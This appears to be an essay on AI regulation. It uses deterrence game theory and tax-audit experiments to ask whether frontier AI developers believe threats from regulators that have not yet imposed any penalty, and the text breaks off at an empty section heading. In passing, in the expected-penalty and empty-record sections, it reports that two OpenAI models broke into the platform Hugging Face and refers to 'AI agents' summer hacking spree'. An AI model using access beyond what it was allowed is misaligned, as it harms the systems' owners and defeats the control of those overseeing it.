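# Whether AI developers believe regulators' threats before any penalty has been imposed

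## What regulators threaten AI developers with, and what it means to believe them

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Since 2024, the European Union and three American states (California, New York and Illinois) have passed laws aimed at these companies. The laws require developers to assess whether their models could cause severe harm, to publish or file much of what they find, and to report serious incidents. Developers that don't comply can be fined, and EU authorities can also order a model off the market.

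By early December 2026, no regulator had announced a penalty under any of these laws. The European Commission and California's attorney general are untested regulators, meaning they have the legal power to punish but have not yet used it under the law in question. Regulators in New York and Illinois will be in the same position from 1 January 2027. Until the first fine, a threat can influence developers only through what they expect to happen.

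### The four laws

The American laws share a design. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes it as oversight built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The first of these laws was California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of September 2025, usually called SB 53. Its fines apply to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and take in more than $500 million a year. The law, reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires these companies to publish a "frontier AI framework" setting out how they manage catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk covers a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

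A large developer breaks SB 53 if it fails to publish or transmit a required document, fails to report a critical safety incident, makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, or doesn't follow its own framework. None of these requirements sets a level of safety that a model must reach. As the law is written, a developer could train a dangerous model, describe it truthfully, follow a complete but undemanding framework, and face no penalty.

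New York and Illinois adopted most of this. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act reached its final form when the governor signed an amendment on 27 March 2026 (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The act adds a higher maximum penalty for repeat violations and a small daily fine for developers that do not register (New York State Senate, 2026). In July 2026, Illinois became the first state to require independent safety audits (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). The audits do not begin until 2028, a year after the law takes effect (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*). The version that the Illinois Senate passed also delays the duty to have a framework until 2028 (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*).

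The EU's AI Act reaches further, covering every provider of a general-purpose AI model on the European market and adding duties for models that pose "systemic risk". The penalty clause, the European Commission's *Article 101*, allows the Commission to fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules. The Commission may also fine a provider that gives misleading information, ignores an order to take corrective measures, or refuses access to a model the Commission wants to evaluate. A developer can therefore be fined even if no one has found its model unsafe. Stan (2026) notes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that refusing an information request is enough on its own to incur a fine.

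| Law | Enforcer | Maximum penalty | Powers begin | Penalties by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | European Commission, through its AI Office | 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; the Commission can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model | 2 August 2026 | None announced |
| California, SB 53 | Attorney General, by civil suit | $1 million per violation | January 2026 | None announced |
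| New York, RAISE Act | Attorney General, by civil suit; an office in the Department of Financial Services for filing failures | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one; $1,000 a day for filing failures | 1 January 2027 | None possible yet |
| Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Attorney General, by civil suit; the state emergency management agency for filing failures | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one; $1,000 a day for filing failures | 1 January 2027, with audits from 2028 | None possible yet |

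Two of the entries in the last column could change soon. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging public nuisance and deceptive safety claims (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026), but a lawsuit is not yet a penalty. In Europe, formal requests for information come well before any fine, and the AI Office sent developers its first ones on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, 2 December).

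### The expected penalty

Economists of law enforcement usually reduce a threat to one number, the expected penalty. It is a product of three factors:

expected penalty = d × w × F

On this account, a developer that cares only about money will break a rule whenever the gain exceeds d × w × F, where d is the chance that the regulator detects a violation, w is the chance that it punishes a violation it has detected, and F is the size of the penalty.

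For a developer with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion, the European maximum is €600 million. If the developer puts the chance of detection at 40% and the chance of punishment after detection at 25%, the expected penalty is €60 million. If it thinks the Commission would punish only one detected violation in fifty, the expected penalty drops to €4.8 million under the same law. These probabilities are invented. An untested regulator's threat is hard to assess because there are no cases from which to estimate real ones.

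A new statute sets only F, and only as an upper limit. Under SB 53 the amount depends on the severity of the violation, and because the law has no rule for counting violations, a court might treat a neglected framework as one breach or as many. The Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of an infringement and any commitments the developer made under a code of practice. The Court of Justice of the European Union can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

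American legislators also lowered their maximum fines before the laws took effect. A California State Assembly committee analysis lists a cut in SB 53's maximum from $10 million. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that New York reduced its maximums from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. For the smallest company that SB 53 can fine, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue, and the share shrinks as the company grows. The European maximum, by contrast, rises with turnover above €500 million, where the 3% limit applies. So even a developer certain of punishment might find a single Californian violation cheap, and whether developers believe the threat matters most where F is large.

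The other two factors depend on what happens after the law passes, though statutes do influence detection, mainly by requiring developers to report their own incidents. California allows 15 days to report a critical safety incident, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. But such incidents are defined narrowly. Under SB 53, theft of a model's weights, the numerical parameters that make up the trained model, counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. A developer that conceals a reportable incident also withholds the information that would expose the violation, so detection then depends on an employee speaking up. SB 53 therefore protects employees who go to the attorney general.

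In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) in the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

### Power, capacity and willingness

People who say that a regulator "can" punish often conflate legal power, capacity and willingness. Legal power is the authority to impose a penalty or ask a court for one. Capacity is the staff, money, technical skill and information needed to find a violation and prove it. Willingness is the readiness to pursue a case, given the cost, the risk of losing in court and the political trouble that may follow.

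A statute can give a regulator authority on a set date, but the capacity to use it takes longer to build. Providers of general-purpose models had duties under the AI Act from August 2025, but the Commission had no authority to enforce them until 2 August 2026. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues argued in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) that regulators would need visibility into how companies develop their models, as well as authority to identify and sanction non-compliance. Visibility is much harder to legislate. Under California's SB 53, frontier developers design their own risk management, and government bodies are supposed to verify what they claim. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a report written with a group led by Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, observes that these developers hold much of the relevant expertise.

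In the formula, capacity raises both d and w, since a regulator that cannot prove a violation will struggle to punish it. Willingness affects only w. No legislature has made punishment automatic. The Commission "may impose" fines, and New York's attorney general "may bring" a civil action. In all three states, only the attorney general can seek the main penalties, so enforcement depends heavily on one elected politician's priorities. Officials can announce that they are willing to punish, though how far a developer should trust such an announcement is a separate question. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesman as saying in September 2026 that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models".

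A threat is credible when its target expects the regulator to carry it out if the target does the forbidden thing. Credibility in this sense depends on the developer's beliefs, so a threat can be credible even if it is a bluff that the regulator would drop if someone defied it. If developers obey, nobody finds out that the regulator would not have acted. Developers may also defy a regulator that does intend to act, and then be surprised by the first fine.

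Specific deterrence is the effect of a penalty on the later conduct of the firm that paid it. General deterrence is the effect on everyone else, including the effect of a threat that the regulator has not yet carried out. No firm has paid a penalty under the four laws in the table, so there can have been no specific deterrence under them yet. If the penalties in these laws have changed any developer's behaviour so far, they have done so through general deterrence, by threat alone.

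### Reading an empty record

An enforcement record consists of the penalties a regulator has imposed and the violations it knew about but left unpunished. Regulators have imposed no penalties under these laws, and outsiders mostly can't see whether they have left known violations unpunished. At least four different situations would look the same from outside, so the lack of penalties doesn't show that the regulators are weak.

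There may be no penalties because developers are complying. The threat would then have worked as well as it could, but penalty statistics would not show it.

They may be breaking the rules without anyone noticing. A willing regulator with poor information has the same empty record as an unwilling one.

Regulators may be preparing cases. The Commission must send a developer its preliminary findings and hear the reply before it can impose a fine, and by early December it had held its powers for only four months. Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* that the state's attorney general accuses OpenAI of stonewalling state investigations, so California was investigating the matter before it sued.

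Or the regulator may know of violations and have decided not to act on them. Only this last possibility should make a developer think the threat is a bluff.

A short record without penalties is weak evidence that a regulator's threats are empty. Suppose developers commit 20 violations in a year, and a fairly determined regulator detects one in ten and punishes half of those it detects. Each violation then has a 5% chance of ending in a penalty. If the cases are independent, the chance of a year with no penalty is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36%, even if every case closes immediately. The evidence gets stronger as years without penalties accumulate, and it does so much faster when outsiders can see violations that went unpunished.

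Outsiders currently see few incident reports, because reports under SB 53 are exempt from California's public records law, and New York and Illinois have similar exemptions. From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary, without names, of the incidents it has reviewed. New York's first such summary is due in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029. These summaries will be hard to use as enforcement records, because a developer that reports an incident on time has complied with the reporting rule, while an incident that a developer unlawfully failed to report would be missing from the summary.

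## Theory: when a threat from an untested regulator is believed

The formula for the expected penalty comes from the economics of crime. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, proposed that a person commits an offence when its expected benefit exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. Offenders needn't have unusual motives, in his view. They face different costs and benefits from other people. For a developer that cares only about expected profit, Becker's condition is:

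violate if G > d × w × F

Here G is the gain from the violation, and the right-hand side is the expected penalty.

A developer that is indifferent to risk considers only the size of the fine multiplied by the chance of paying it. If detection is equally likely, a €300 million fine that follows 5% of detected violations deters as much as a €30 million fine that follows half of them. Becker saw that governments could use this to save money, because catching and convicting offenders takes police, judges and lawyers, while a higher fine costs the state almost nothing. If offenders are indifferent to risk, the cheapest policy is to let the chance of punishment fall towards zero and raise the penalty to compensate. A law that combines a very large maximum fine with a small enforcement staff is close to this policy, whether or not its drafters intended it.

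Becker also gave reasons why the policy might fail. People with experience of the courts commonly thought that offenders respond more to the chance of conviction than to the severity of the sentence, which in his model implies that offenders like risk. A risk-averse company would instead fear a rare but enormous fine more than the formula suggests. He also noted that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when punishments are very high. In that case w depends on F, and if doubling the fine halves the chance that a court imposes it, the expected penalty doesn't change.

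In Becker's model, society chooses the chance of punishment in advance, along with the fine. In practice, w depends on what officials decide after a violation.

### A regulator that can decide not to punish

By the time a regulator detects a violation, a fine can no longer prevent it. The regulator must still pay for the case and take on its legal and political risks, and if the fine goes to the treasury, the agency gets none of the money. Considered on its own, the case may do the regulator more harm than good. A developer that works this out will expect w to be zero, which makes the expected penalty zero even if the fine is €300 million.

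Reinganum and Wilde (2017), in *Credibility and Law Enforcement*, added to the economic model of crime the constraint that a sanction must still be the best choice for society after the offence. They argued that the usual assumption, that the state binds itself in advance, doesn't fit the institutions of American law enforcement.

The economist Thomas Schelling had described the general problem decades earlier, in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956). Some threats merely inform the other side of what the threatener would want to do anyway. Schelling was more interested in threats that the threatener would prefer not to carry out, such as a costly strike over a few cents an hour. The threatener has a reason to bind himself to such a threat, because if it works he never has to carry it out. Schelling called binding oneself in this way a commitment. For a regulator, a commitment is a step taken in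 advance that makes backing down damaging or impossible.

One way to make a commitment is to stake a reputation on it. In Schelling's example, an insurance company can threaten to sue over a car accident more convincingly than a private citizen can, because the insurer has many later accidents to settle. Suing over one dented car may lose money, but it builds a reputation for suing that helps the insurer in those later settlements.

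A regulator resembles the insurer because it will deal with several developers over many years. A case against one developer that isn't worth bringing on its own could therefore be worthwhile if it deters the others. Game theorists found this hard to justify, even though it seems obvious.

### The chain-store paradox

The difficulty is known as the chain-store paradox, after a game devised by the economist Reinhard Selten. A chain store has branches in many towns. In each town, one after another, a local competitor decides whether to open a rival shop. The chain can respond with a price war or share the market. A price war costs it more than sharing in any single town, but intuitively it should fight the first few rivals to scare off the others.

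In a regulatory version of the chain-store game, a regulator replaces the chain store and 20 developers replace the rivals. Each developer decides in turn whether to violate a rule, after seeing what happened to the earlier ones. The regulator loses a little each time it punishes.

If the last of 20 developers violates, the regulator has no later developer to deter, so it won't punish. The 20th developer knows this and violates. Punishing the 19th therefore can't influence the 20th, so the regulator has no reason to do it, and the 19th violates too. The same reasoning applies to the 18th and so on back to the first, so every developer violates and the regulator never punishes.

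Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, pointed out an odd implication of the chain-store argument. Even if the store had for some reason fought every previous rival, the next one would still expect a peaceful reception. They traced this result to the assumption that everyone knows the store's payoffs, knows that everyone else knows them, and so on. Developers facing an untested regulator know far less about it than this assumption requires.

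### How a little doubt makes the threat credible

Milgrom and Roberts showed that a small doubt about the chain store's motives is enough to make reputation matter. Kreps and Wilson's *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (1982) reaches the same result with a simpler kind of doubt. In their model, rivals don't know whether the chain store is weak, meaning that it loses by fighting, or strong, meaning that it would rather fight than give way.

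A tough regulator is one that would rather punish a violation than let it pass. It might be an attorney general who wins votes by suing technology companies, or an official who regards enforcement as a duty whatever the consequences. A weak regulator is worse off if it punishes a violation, and would do so only to influence the developers it deals with later.

The case of two developers is simple enough to work through in full. The regulator receives *a* when a developer complies, where *a* is greater than 1. It receives 0 when it ignores a violation, and a weak regulator receives −1 when it punishes one. A developer receives 0 for complying, *b* for an unpunished violation and *b* − 1 for a punished one, where *b* lies between 0 and 1. In terms of Becker's condition, *b* is *G*/(*d* × *F*), the chance of punishment above which a developer does better by complying.

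No developer comes after the second, so only a tough regulator will punish it. The second developer therefore complies if it thinks the chance that the regulator is tough is greater than b.

Suppose the first developer has broken the rules, the regulator is weak, and both developers initially believed it was tough with probability p. If p is greater than b, the weak regulator punishes. Punishing lowers its payoff by 1 but keeps the second developer compliant, which is worth a. Letting the violation pass would reveal its weakness.

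The harder case is when p is less than b. If weak regulators always punished, a punishment would tell the second developer nothing. It would still think the regulator was probably weak, and would violate, so the weak regulator would have paid for nothing. But if weak regulators never punished, a punishment would prove toughness. A weak regulator could then buy the second developer's compliance for a cost of 1, and would want to do so. Neither pattern can last. In equilibrium, the weak regulator punishes some of the time, with probability

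(1 − b) × p / ((1 − p) × b)

The weak regulator punishes just often enough that, by Bayes' rule, a second developer that has seen a punishment believes the regulator is tough with probability b. That developer is then indifferent between complying and violating, and complies with probability 1/a. The weak regulator's expected reward for punishing is therefore a × 1/a, or 1, which equals what it loses by punishing.

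Every tough regulator and some weak ones would punish the first developer, so its total chance of being punished is p/b. It complies if p/b is greater than b, which means p must be greater than b².

Suppose a developer complies only if the chance of punishment is above 50% (b = 0.5), and the chance that the regulator is tough is 30% (p = 0.3). A lone developer would not be deterred. With a second developer watching, however, even a weak regulator would punish the first with a probability of about 43%. This raises the total chance of punishment to 60%, so the first developer complies, even though the regulator is probably weak. If p were 0.2 instead, the total chance would be 40% and the first developer would take the risk. If the regulator then punished it, the second developer would raise its estimate of the chance that the regulator is tough from 20% to 50%.

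Each extra developer multiplies the threshold by b, so with n developers still to come, the first complies when p is greater than b to the power of n. With b = 0.5 and ten developers, the threshold is about one in a thousand. Kreps and Wilson likewise find that with more than ten stages left, a one-in-a-thousand chance that the chain store likes fighting is enough to keep rivals out.

Threats from an untested regulator with a long future may be more credible than its lack of past penalties suggests. Its first case influences more later decisions than any other, so even a weak regulator has a strong reason to punish and would carry out its threat. The threat becomes a bluff only towards the end, when few decisions remain for its reputation to influence.

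Milgrom and Roberts showed that deterrence can survive when the developer facing the threat knows that the regulator is weak. Their example, with its two potential entrants recast as developers, has three equally likely situations. In the first, the regulator always punishes. In the other two, it loses 0.2 by punishing, gets nothing for letting a violation pass, and gets 1 when a developer complies. The first developer always knows which situation it is in. The second can recognise the third situation but can't tell the first two apart. A regulator that dislikes punishing doesn't know whether the second developer is aware of that dislike.

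If this regulator lets the first developer's violation pass, the second developer learns that the regulator is unwilling to punish and violates too. If it punishes, it loses 0.2 but has an even chance of keeping the second developer unsure enough to comply, for an expected return of 0.3. The regulator therefore punishes, and the first developer complies even when both of them know that punishing is a loss in itself. So a developer with excellent contacts inside an agency might still obey because other developers have worse ones.

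### When a regulator has less reason to build a reputation

These results depend on the future being valuable. Milgrom and Roberts found that a reputation is worth more, and that a firm will give up more to acquire it, the more often and the sooner the firm can use it. This is a problem for regulators of frontier developers, because few companies train the most capable models, whereas a tax authority deals with millions of taxpayers. These regulators' opportunities to use a reputation have to come mostly from repeated dealings with the same companies, over each new model, safety framework and incident report. Kreps and Wilson found that in their basic model it makes no difference whether the chain store faces many rivals once each or one rival many times.

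A long wait between cases can also remove Kreps and Wilson's reputation effect. The effect disappears if a weak regulator values the next case at less than 1/(a + 1) of the present one, because even an endless run of compliance would then not make up for what the regulator loses by punishing once. With a = 2, the cut-off is one third. An attorney general who expects to leave office before the next case might discount the future at least that heavily. Developers would then be right to rely only on their initial guess about whether the regulator is tough.

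Developers also have reputations to protect. Kreps and Wilson analysed a second game in which the chain store faces the same opponent repeatedly and doesn't know whether that opponent is weak or strong. A strong opponent enters even if it is certain of a fight. Both sides may then keep fighting at a loss, each hoping the other will give in first, because a side that concedes once does worse for the rest of the game. A frontier developer that expects to deal with the European Commission for many years is in a similar position. Paying the first fine quietly might invite more demands, so the developer has a reason to litigate even when the fine is smaller than the legal bills. The first penalty under a new law could therefore take years to become final, and until then other developers wouldn't know whether it would be upheld.

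### Learning from a regulator's first decisions

In Kreps and Wilson's model, a tough regulator always punishes, so a single unpunished violation permanently marks a regulator as weak. In practice, a determined regulator may drop a case because the evidence is poor, and a timid one may act after a scandal. A simpler calculation that allows for such cases shows how much developers could learn from one decision.

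Under the EU's AI Act, a developer with a worldwide turnover of €10 billion faces a maximum fine of 3%, or €300 million. Suppose a violation would be worth €50 million to the developer, perhaps because it could release a model some weeks earlier, and the Commission would have a 30% chance of detecting it. Then d × F is €90 million, and the developer complies only if w is greater than 50/90, or about 0.56.

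The developer gives a 20% chance that the regulator is tough. A tough regulator fines 90% of the violations it detects, and a weak one fines 10%. Apart from the 3%, all these numbers are invented. Before the regulator has done anything, the developer's estimate of w is

0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26

The expected penalty is 0.26 × €90 million, or about €23 million, so the developer violates.

Suppose the regulator now fines another company for a comparable violation. By Bayes' rule, the chance that it is tough becomes 0.18/0.26, or 69%. The estimate of w rises to 0.65 and the expected penalty to €59 million, so the developer complies. If the regulator had instead openly left that violation unpunished, the chance that it is tough would have fallen to 0.02/0.74, or just under 3%, and w to 0.12.

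| What the developer has seen | Chance that the regulator is tough | Estimate of w | Expected penalty | Response when G is €50 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% | 0.26 | €23 million | Violates |
| One fine | 69% | 0.65 | €59 million | Complies |
| One detected violation left unpunished | 3% | 0.12 | €11 million | Violates |
| One violation and no fine, with detection uncertain | 16% | 0.23 | €20 million | Violates |
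| One detected violation left unpunished, then one fine | 20% | 0.26 | €23 million | Violates |
| One detected violation left unpunished, then two fines | 69% | 0.65 | €59 million | Complies |

With these numbers, each fine multiplies the odds that the regulator is tough by nine, and each known failure to punish divides them by nine. A regulator known to have left its first case unpunished then needs two fines to reach the odds that one fine would have given it at the start.

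In the fourth row, the developer knows that a competitor broke the rule but can't tell whether the regulator noticed. The estimate of w falls only slightly, from 0.26 to 0.23. A regulator that investigates in private and drops cases without announcing it can avoid much of the damage to its reputation.

Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, describe similar learning among polluting factories. A plant may raise its estimate of the expected penalty when the regulator fines any plant in the same jurisdiction, and lower it when the regulator leaves several violations unpunished. Plants also give more weight to recent events if they believe the regulator may be changing. A regulator's reputation therefore fades unless the regulator renews it. In the three American states, a change of attorney general could move developers' estimates most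 of the way back to their initial guess.

The result depends heavily on G and F. If the violation were worth only €20 million, the developer would comply whenever w was above 0.22, even if the regulator had never imposed a fine. If the developer expected a fine of €100 million instead of the maximum, d × F would be €30 million, and a violation worth €50 million would be worthwhile even if the regulator were certain to punish every violation it detected. The American laws have this problem to a greater degree. With a 30% chance of detection, SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation can deter only violations worth less than $300,000 each, however tough the regulator's reputation, unless a court counts many violations or the developer fears something besides the fine.

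The calculation also leaves out the strategic reasoning in Kreps and Wilson's model, because it assumes that a weak regulator punishes 10% of the time whatever is at stake. A developer that expected a weak regulator to build a reputation would be more cautious. With b at 0.56 and three cases still to come, it would comply if it thought the chance that the regulator was tough was above 0.56 cubed, or about 17%. A developer that put that chance at 20%, as before, would therefore comply even if the regulator had never fined anyone. Whether an untested regulator's threat works can thus depend on how far ahead the developer thinks the regulator's officials are planning.

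### Cheap signals and costly ones

A regulator may want to persuade developers that it is tough before it has a case ready. Whether an action persuades them depends on how much more likely a tough regulator is to take it than a weak one.

A speech is poor evidence that a regulator is tough, because a weak regulator can promise vigorous enforcement just as easily. If both would make the same speech, a developer that put the chance of a tough regulator at 20% should not change its estimate after hearing it. When a Commission spokesman raised the possibility of model recalls in September 2026, he was only describing legal powers. The quoted remark named no developer, violation or date, so no later inaction could contradict it.

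A regulator puts more of its reputation at risk with a specific threat than with a vague one. Schelling observed that a negotiator can stake a reputation on a position only if other people can see both the position and the outcome. If an attorney general announced that she would sue every large developer without a published safety framework on 1 March, anyone could check on 2 March whether she had done so, and a weak attorney general would therefore have good reason not to make the announcement.

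A high maximum fine is also weak evidence about the regulator, because legislators chose it and the agency gave up nothing. It raises F, which matters a great deal to a developer that already expects enforcement, but it doesn't help anyone judge whether w is 0.1 or 0.9.

Hiring investigators and lawyers costs money, and a regulator that never intended to bring a case would have less reason to spend it. Staff also change the calculation directly, whatever the regulator's motives for hiring them. If new staff raised the chance of detection in the example from 30% to 50%, the developer would comply once w was above 0.33 instead of 0.56. It would then need to believe there was a 29% chance that the regulator was tough, down from 57%. Salaried litigators also make the regulator's next case cheaper to bring.

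A regulator risks still more by opening a formal case, because closing it without a result is embarrassing. Suppose a tough regulator would open a case in its first year with a probability of 60% and a weak one with a probability of 20%. Seeing a case opened would raise a developer's estimate of the chance that the regulator is tough from 20% to 43%, and w to 0.44. That still wouldn't deter the developer with €50 million to gain. Two independent signals of this strength would, and together they'd raise the estimate exactly as much as one fine. By this reasoning, other developers should learn more from California's lawsuit against OpenAI than from any speech by the attorney general, though less than they would from a judgment or a large settlement.

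Small fines are ambiguous evidence that a regulator will carry out its larger threats. Schelling recommended dividing a large threat into a series of smaller ones, so that the threatener can punish the first few transgressions to show that it means to carry out the rest. A regulator could begin with late filings and unanswered information requests, where violations are easy to prove. But if these fines are so easy to impose that even a weak regulator would impose them, developers learn little about how the regulator would treat a serious violation by a powerful company. They learn most from a fine that was plainly unpleasant for the regulator to impose.

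### Commitment devices

Legislators can also try to make a regulator's character matter less by writing the law so that even a reluctant agency punishes violations. Schelling advised leaving as little room as possible for judgment. After a violation, the regulator and the violator both have an interest in avoiding an expensive fight, and any loophole lets them do so. His example was police officers who carry numbered traffic tickets that they can't erase. If an officer writes down the licence number before speaking to the driver, the driver can't talk the officer out of the ticket.

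The closest legal equivalent is a duty to act, under which an agency must open a case or impose a penalty when it finds a violation. None of the four laws imposes one for its main penalties. Such a duty would raise w for violations that the agency has formally recorded, but a reluctant agency could record fewer of them, for instance by describing a breach as a matter for further dialogue. The duty would also force a small office to spend time on trivial breaches. It probably works best for violations that leave no room for interpretation, such as a missing document. Schelling similarly wrote that a threat must attach to visible deeds, even if that means penalising the carrying of weapons instead of their use. Several of the American requirements are of this type, since anyone can see whether a developer has published a framework, although it is much harder to see whether the developer has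 followed it.

A published penalty schedule commits a regulator to an amount. Schelling described how vagueness can make a threat hard to believe. In 1950 the American agency that ran the Marshall Plan announced that it would give more aid to European countries with sound policies and less to the others. It hadn't fixed the base amounts, which would depend partly on judgment, so nobody could have told afterwards whether it had rewarded or penalised anyone. The plan, he wrote, "suffered from implausibility". Similarly, the AI Act sets only a maximum fine and a list of factors to consider, so if a developer paid €20 million, outsiders couldn't easily tell whether the Commission had been severe or had backed down. A schedule with starting amounts for each type of violation would let them judge. New York and Illinois set daily fines for filing failures in this way, though the sums are trivial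 for a frontier developer. The disadvantage of a precise schedule is that a developer can compare the fine with G, and break the rule and pay whenever G is higher.

A private right to sue lets people with different incentives decide whether to enforce the law. Someone harmed by a violation may want compensation and doesn't care whether the agency has a good relationship with the developer. The number of potential plaintiffs also helps. Schelling pointed out that if a person commits himself by betting with a third party, the other side can pay the third party to cancel the bet, but bets with many people may be too expensive to undo. Similarly, a developer can negotiate with one attorney general much more easily than with thousands of potential plaintiffs. The three state laws don't use a private right to sue for their main penalties. It would also do less for rules about preventing catastrophes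 than for ordinary consumer law. A developer that ignores its own safety framework may injure nobody for years, and until it does, few people have the standing or the information to sue.

Independent funding protects an agency from legislators who would cut its budget after an unpopular case. This preserves its capacity to punish but does not make it more willing to, since a well-funded agency can still be timid. Funding would have a stronger effect if the agency kept part of the fines it collected. Punishing would then pay for itself, and the regulator would behave like Kreps and Wilson's strong type without needing a reputation. But it would also have a reason to pursue large fines on weak evidence, and courts might notice this.

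Delegation works similarly. Schelling suggested handing a threat over to an agent whose salary or reputation depends on carrying it out, and who suffers none of the other consequences. Besanko and Spulber (1989), in *Delegated Law Enforcement and Noncooperative Behavior*, studied how a policymaker should design incentives for an enforcement agency, and how delegation changes the agency's dealings with potential offenders. A specialised AI enforcement unit whose leaders' careers depended on winning cases would be more threatening than a general office with dozens of other responsibilities. The Commission has partly done this by creating the AI Office, but the power to fine belongs to the Commission as a whole.

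The size of the punishment also affects commitment. Schelling thought that, in principle, no deterrent threat is too large, because a threat that succeeds is never carried out. It becomes too large only when people stop believing it. He compared atomic destruction for small misdemeanours to expensive imprisonment for overtime parking. A recall of a widely used AI model raises a somewhat similar problem, because it would disrupt every business that had built products on the model, and all of them would complain to the Commission. Developers might reasonably doubt that the Commission would order a recall over anything short of a disaster, while still believing that it would impose a fine. Schelling also noted that when a punishment comes only in one large size, the threatened party can proceed in small steps, none of which is serious enough to trigger it.

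### Objections

Companies may not reason like the players in these models. Milgrom and Roberts acknowledged that a firm consists of many people with their own preferences and information, and that nothing guarantees their joint decisions maximise anything. A safety team may take a new law seriously while the executives who set release dates have never read it. Milgrom and Roberts also cite the economist F. M. Scherer, who thought a show of aggression deters rivals if managers extrapolate from past events instead of working out the probabilities afresh. Scherer added that very little was known about how often managers extrapolate in this way.

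This objection is much more serious for an untested regulator than for one with a record. Managers who simply extrapolate will fear an agency that has fined others, as the models predict, but an untested regulator gives them nothing to extrapolate from. Some may treat the absence of fines as the absence of risk, while others may base their expectations on another agency. The result that a one-in-a-thousand doubt can deter requires a developer to think many cases ahead and imagine a weak regulator pretending to be tough, so it is the part of the theory least likely to describe how a company decides.

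The models also assume a definite last case, which regulation doesn't have. Milgrom and Roberts examined a version of the chain-store game that never ends and found a very large number of equilibria. In one, no rival ever enters because the chain store would fight every rival, and in another, every rival enters because it never fights. The payoffs are the same in both, so only the expectations differ. If this version better describes a new regulator's position, game theory can't predict whether developers will believe the regulator's threats. Either belief could sustain itself, and early events that had little to do with the regulator's real motives might decide which one took hold.

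Finally, lawmakers can undo a commitment. A duty to act, a penalty schedule or a protected budget lasts only until the legislature amends it, and developers can lobby for amendments. California and New York both cut their maximum penalties before their laws took effect, so developers have already seen legislators give way. Elections add uncertainty. Langlais and Obidzinski (2015) treat both the level of sanctions and the resources for enforcement as products of electoral competition. They note that spending on enforcement may rise when an official faces re-election, so elections can also strengthen a threat. A commitment is therefore safest where voters would object to its removal, and an unpopular industry may find it hard to weaken even a regulator with little legal protection.

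## Experiments and simulations: how people, firms and model developers respond to a threatened penalty

Economists have used randomized experiments to test how people respond to threats. An authority warns one group but not another, then compares what the two groups do before it has punished anyone. Because people are assigned to the groups at random, any difference too large to be luck must come from the warning, so these experiments measure general deterrence by threat alone.

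### Letters that warned of an audit

In January 1995 the Minnesota Department of Revenue told 1,724 randomly selected taxpayers by letter that it would closely examine the returns they were about to file, and might review earlier years if it found irregularities. Coleman (1996), in *The Minnesota Income Tax Compliance Experiment*, compared the change in what they paid with the change among about 3,400 taxpayers who received no letter.

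Among people with incomes up to $100,000, state tax payments rose by $87 more in the warned group than in the control group, or about 6%. Coleman had included extra people with low incomes and with business income, and when he reweighted the results to match the state's taxpayers, the difference fell to $41, which could have been due to chance. A more precise measure, the balance due when people filed, showed a clearer difference of $51.

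The warning had the most effect on people who could easily hide income. Those with business or farm income who also made quarterly estimated payments paid $186 more than similar people in the control group, almost 10% of their tax, while the others paid $36 more. Blumenthal, Christian and Slemrod (2001), in *Taxpayer response to an increased probability of audit*, analysed the same experiment and found no statistically significant effect on people who had no self-employment or farm income and paid no estimated tax.

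People with incomes above $100,000 reacted differently. Blumenthal and colleagues found that the tax they reported fell sharply relative to the control group, whereas Coleman called their reaction mixed and the net effect slight. Coleman's comparison included only 582 high earners, whose incomes varied widely from year to year. The warned group's tax fell by an average of $288 relative to the control group, but the standard error was $2,482, so the difference is indistinguishable from zero. A test that ranks the changes, which limits the influence of very large ones, did find a modest fall. Yet 21% of the warned high earners added items to their taxable income, compared with 13% of the control group. The typical high earner probably did report less after the warning, but we can't tell from these data how much less.

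Blumenthal, Christian and Slemrod (1998), in *The Determinants of Income Tax Compliance*, suggested that such taxpayers see an audit as a negotiation. On this view, a taxpayer who is sure of an audit but doubts that the auditor will find everything treats the return as an opening offer and starts low to leave room to settle.

Of the people in these experiments, high earners most resemble a frontier developer because they can afford professional advice. A developer that behaved like them might respond to a believable threat of inspection by changing how it presents its compliance, for example by interpreting "reportable incident" more narrowly.

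Minnesota's tax department acted on its threat and began examining the returns of everyone it had warned. But those taxpayers had to decide what to report before they could see whether it would.

### What a threat adds to a letter

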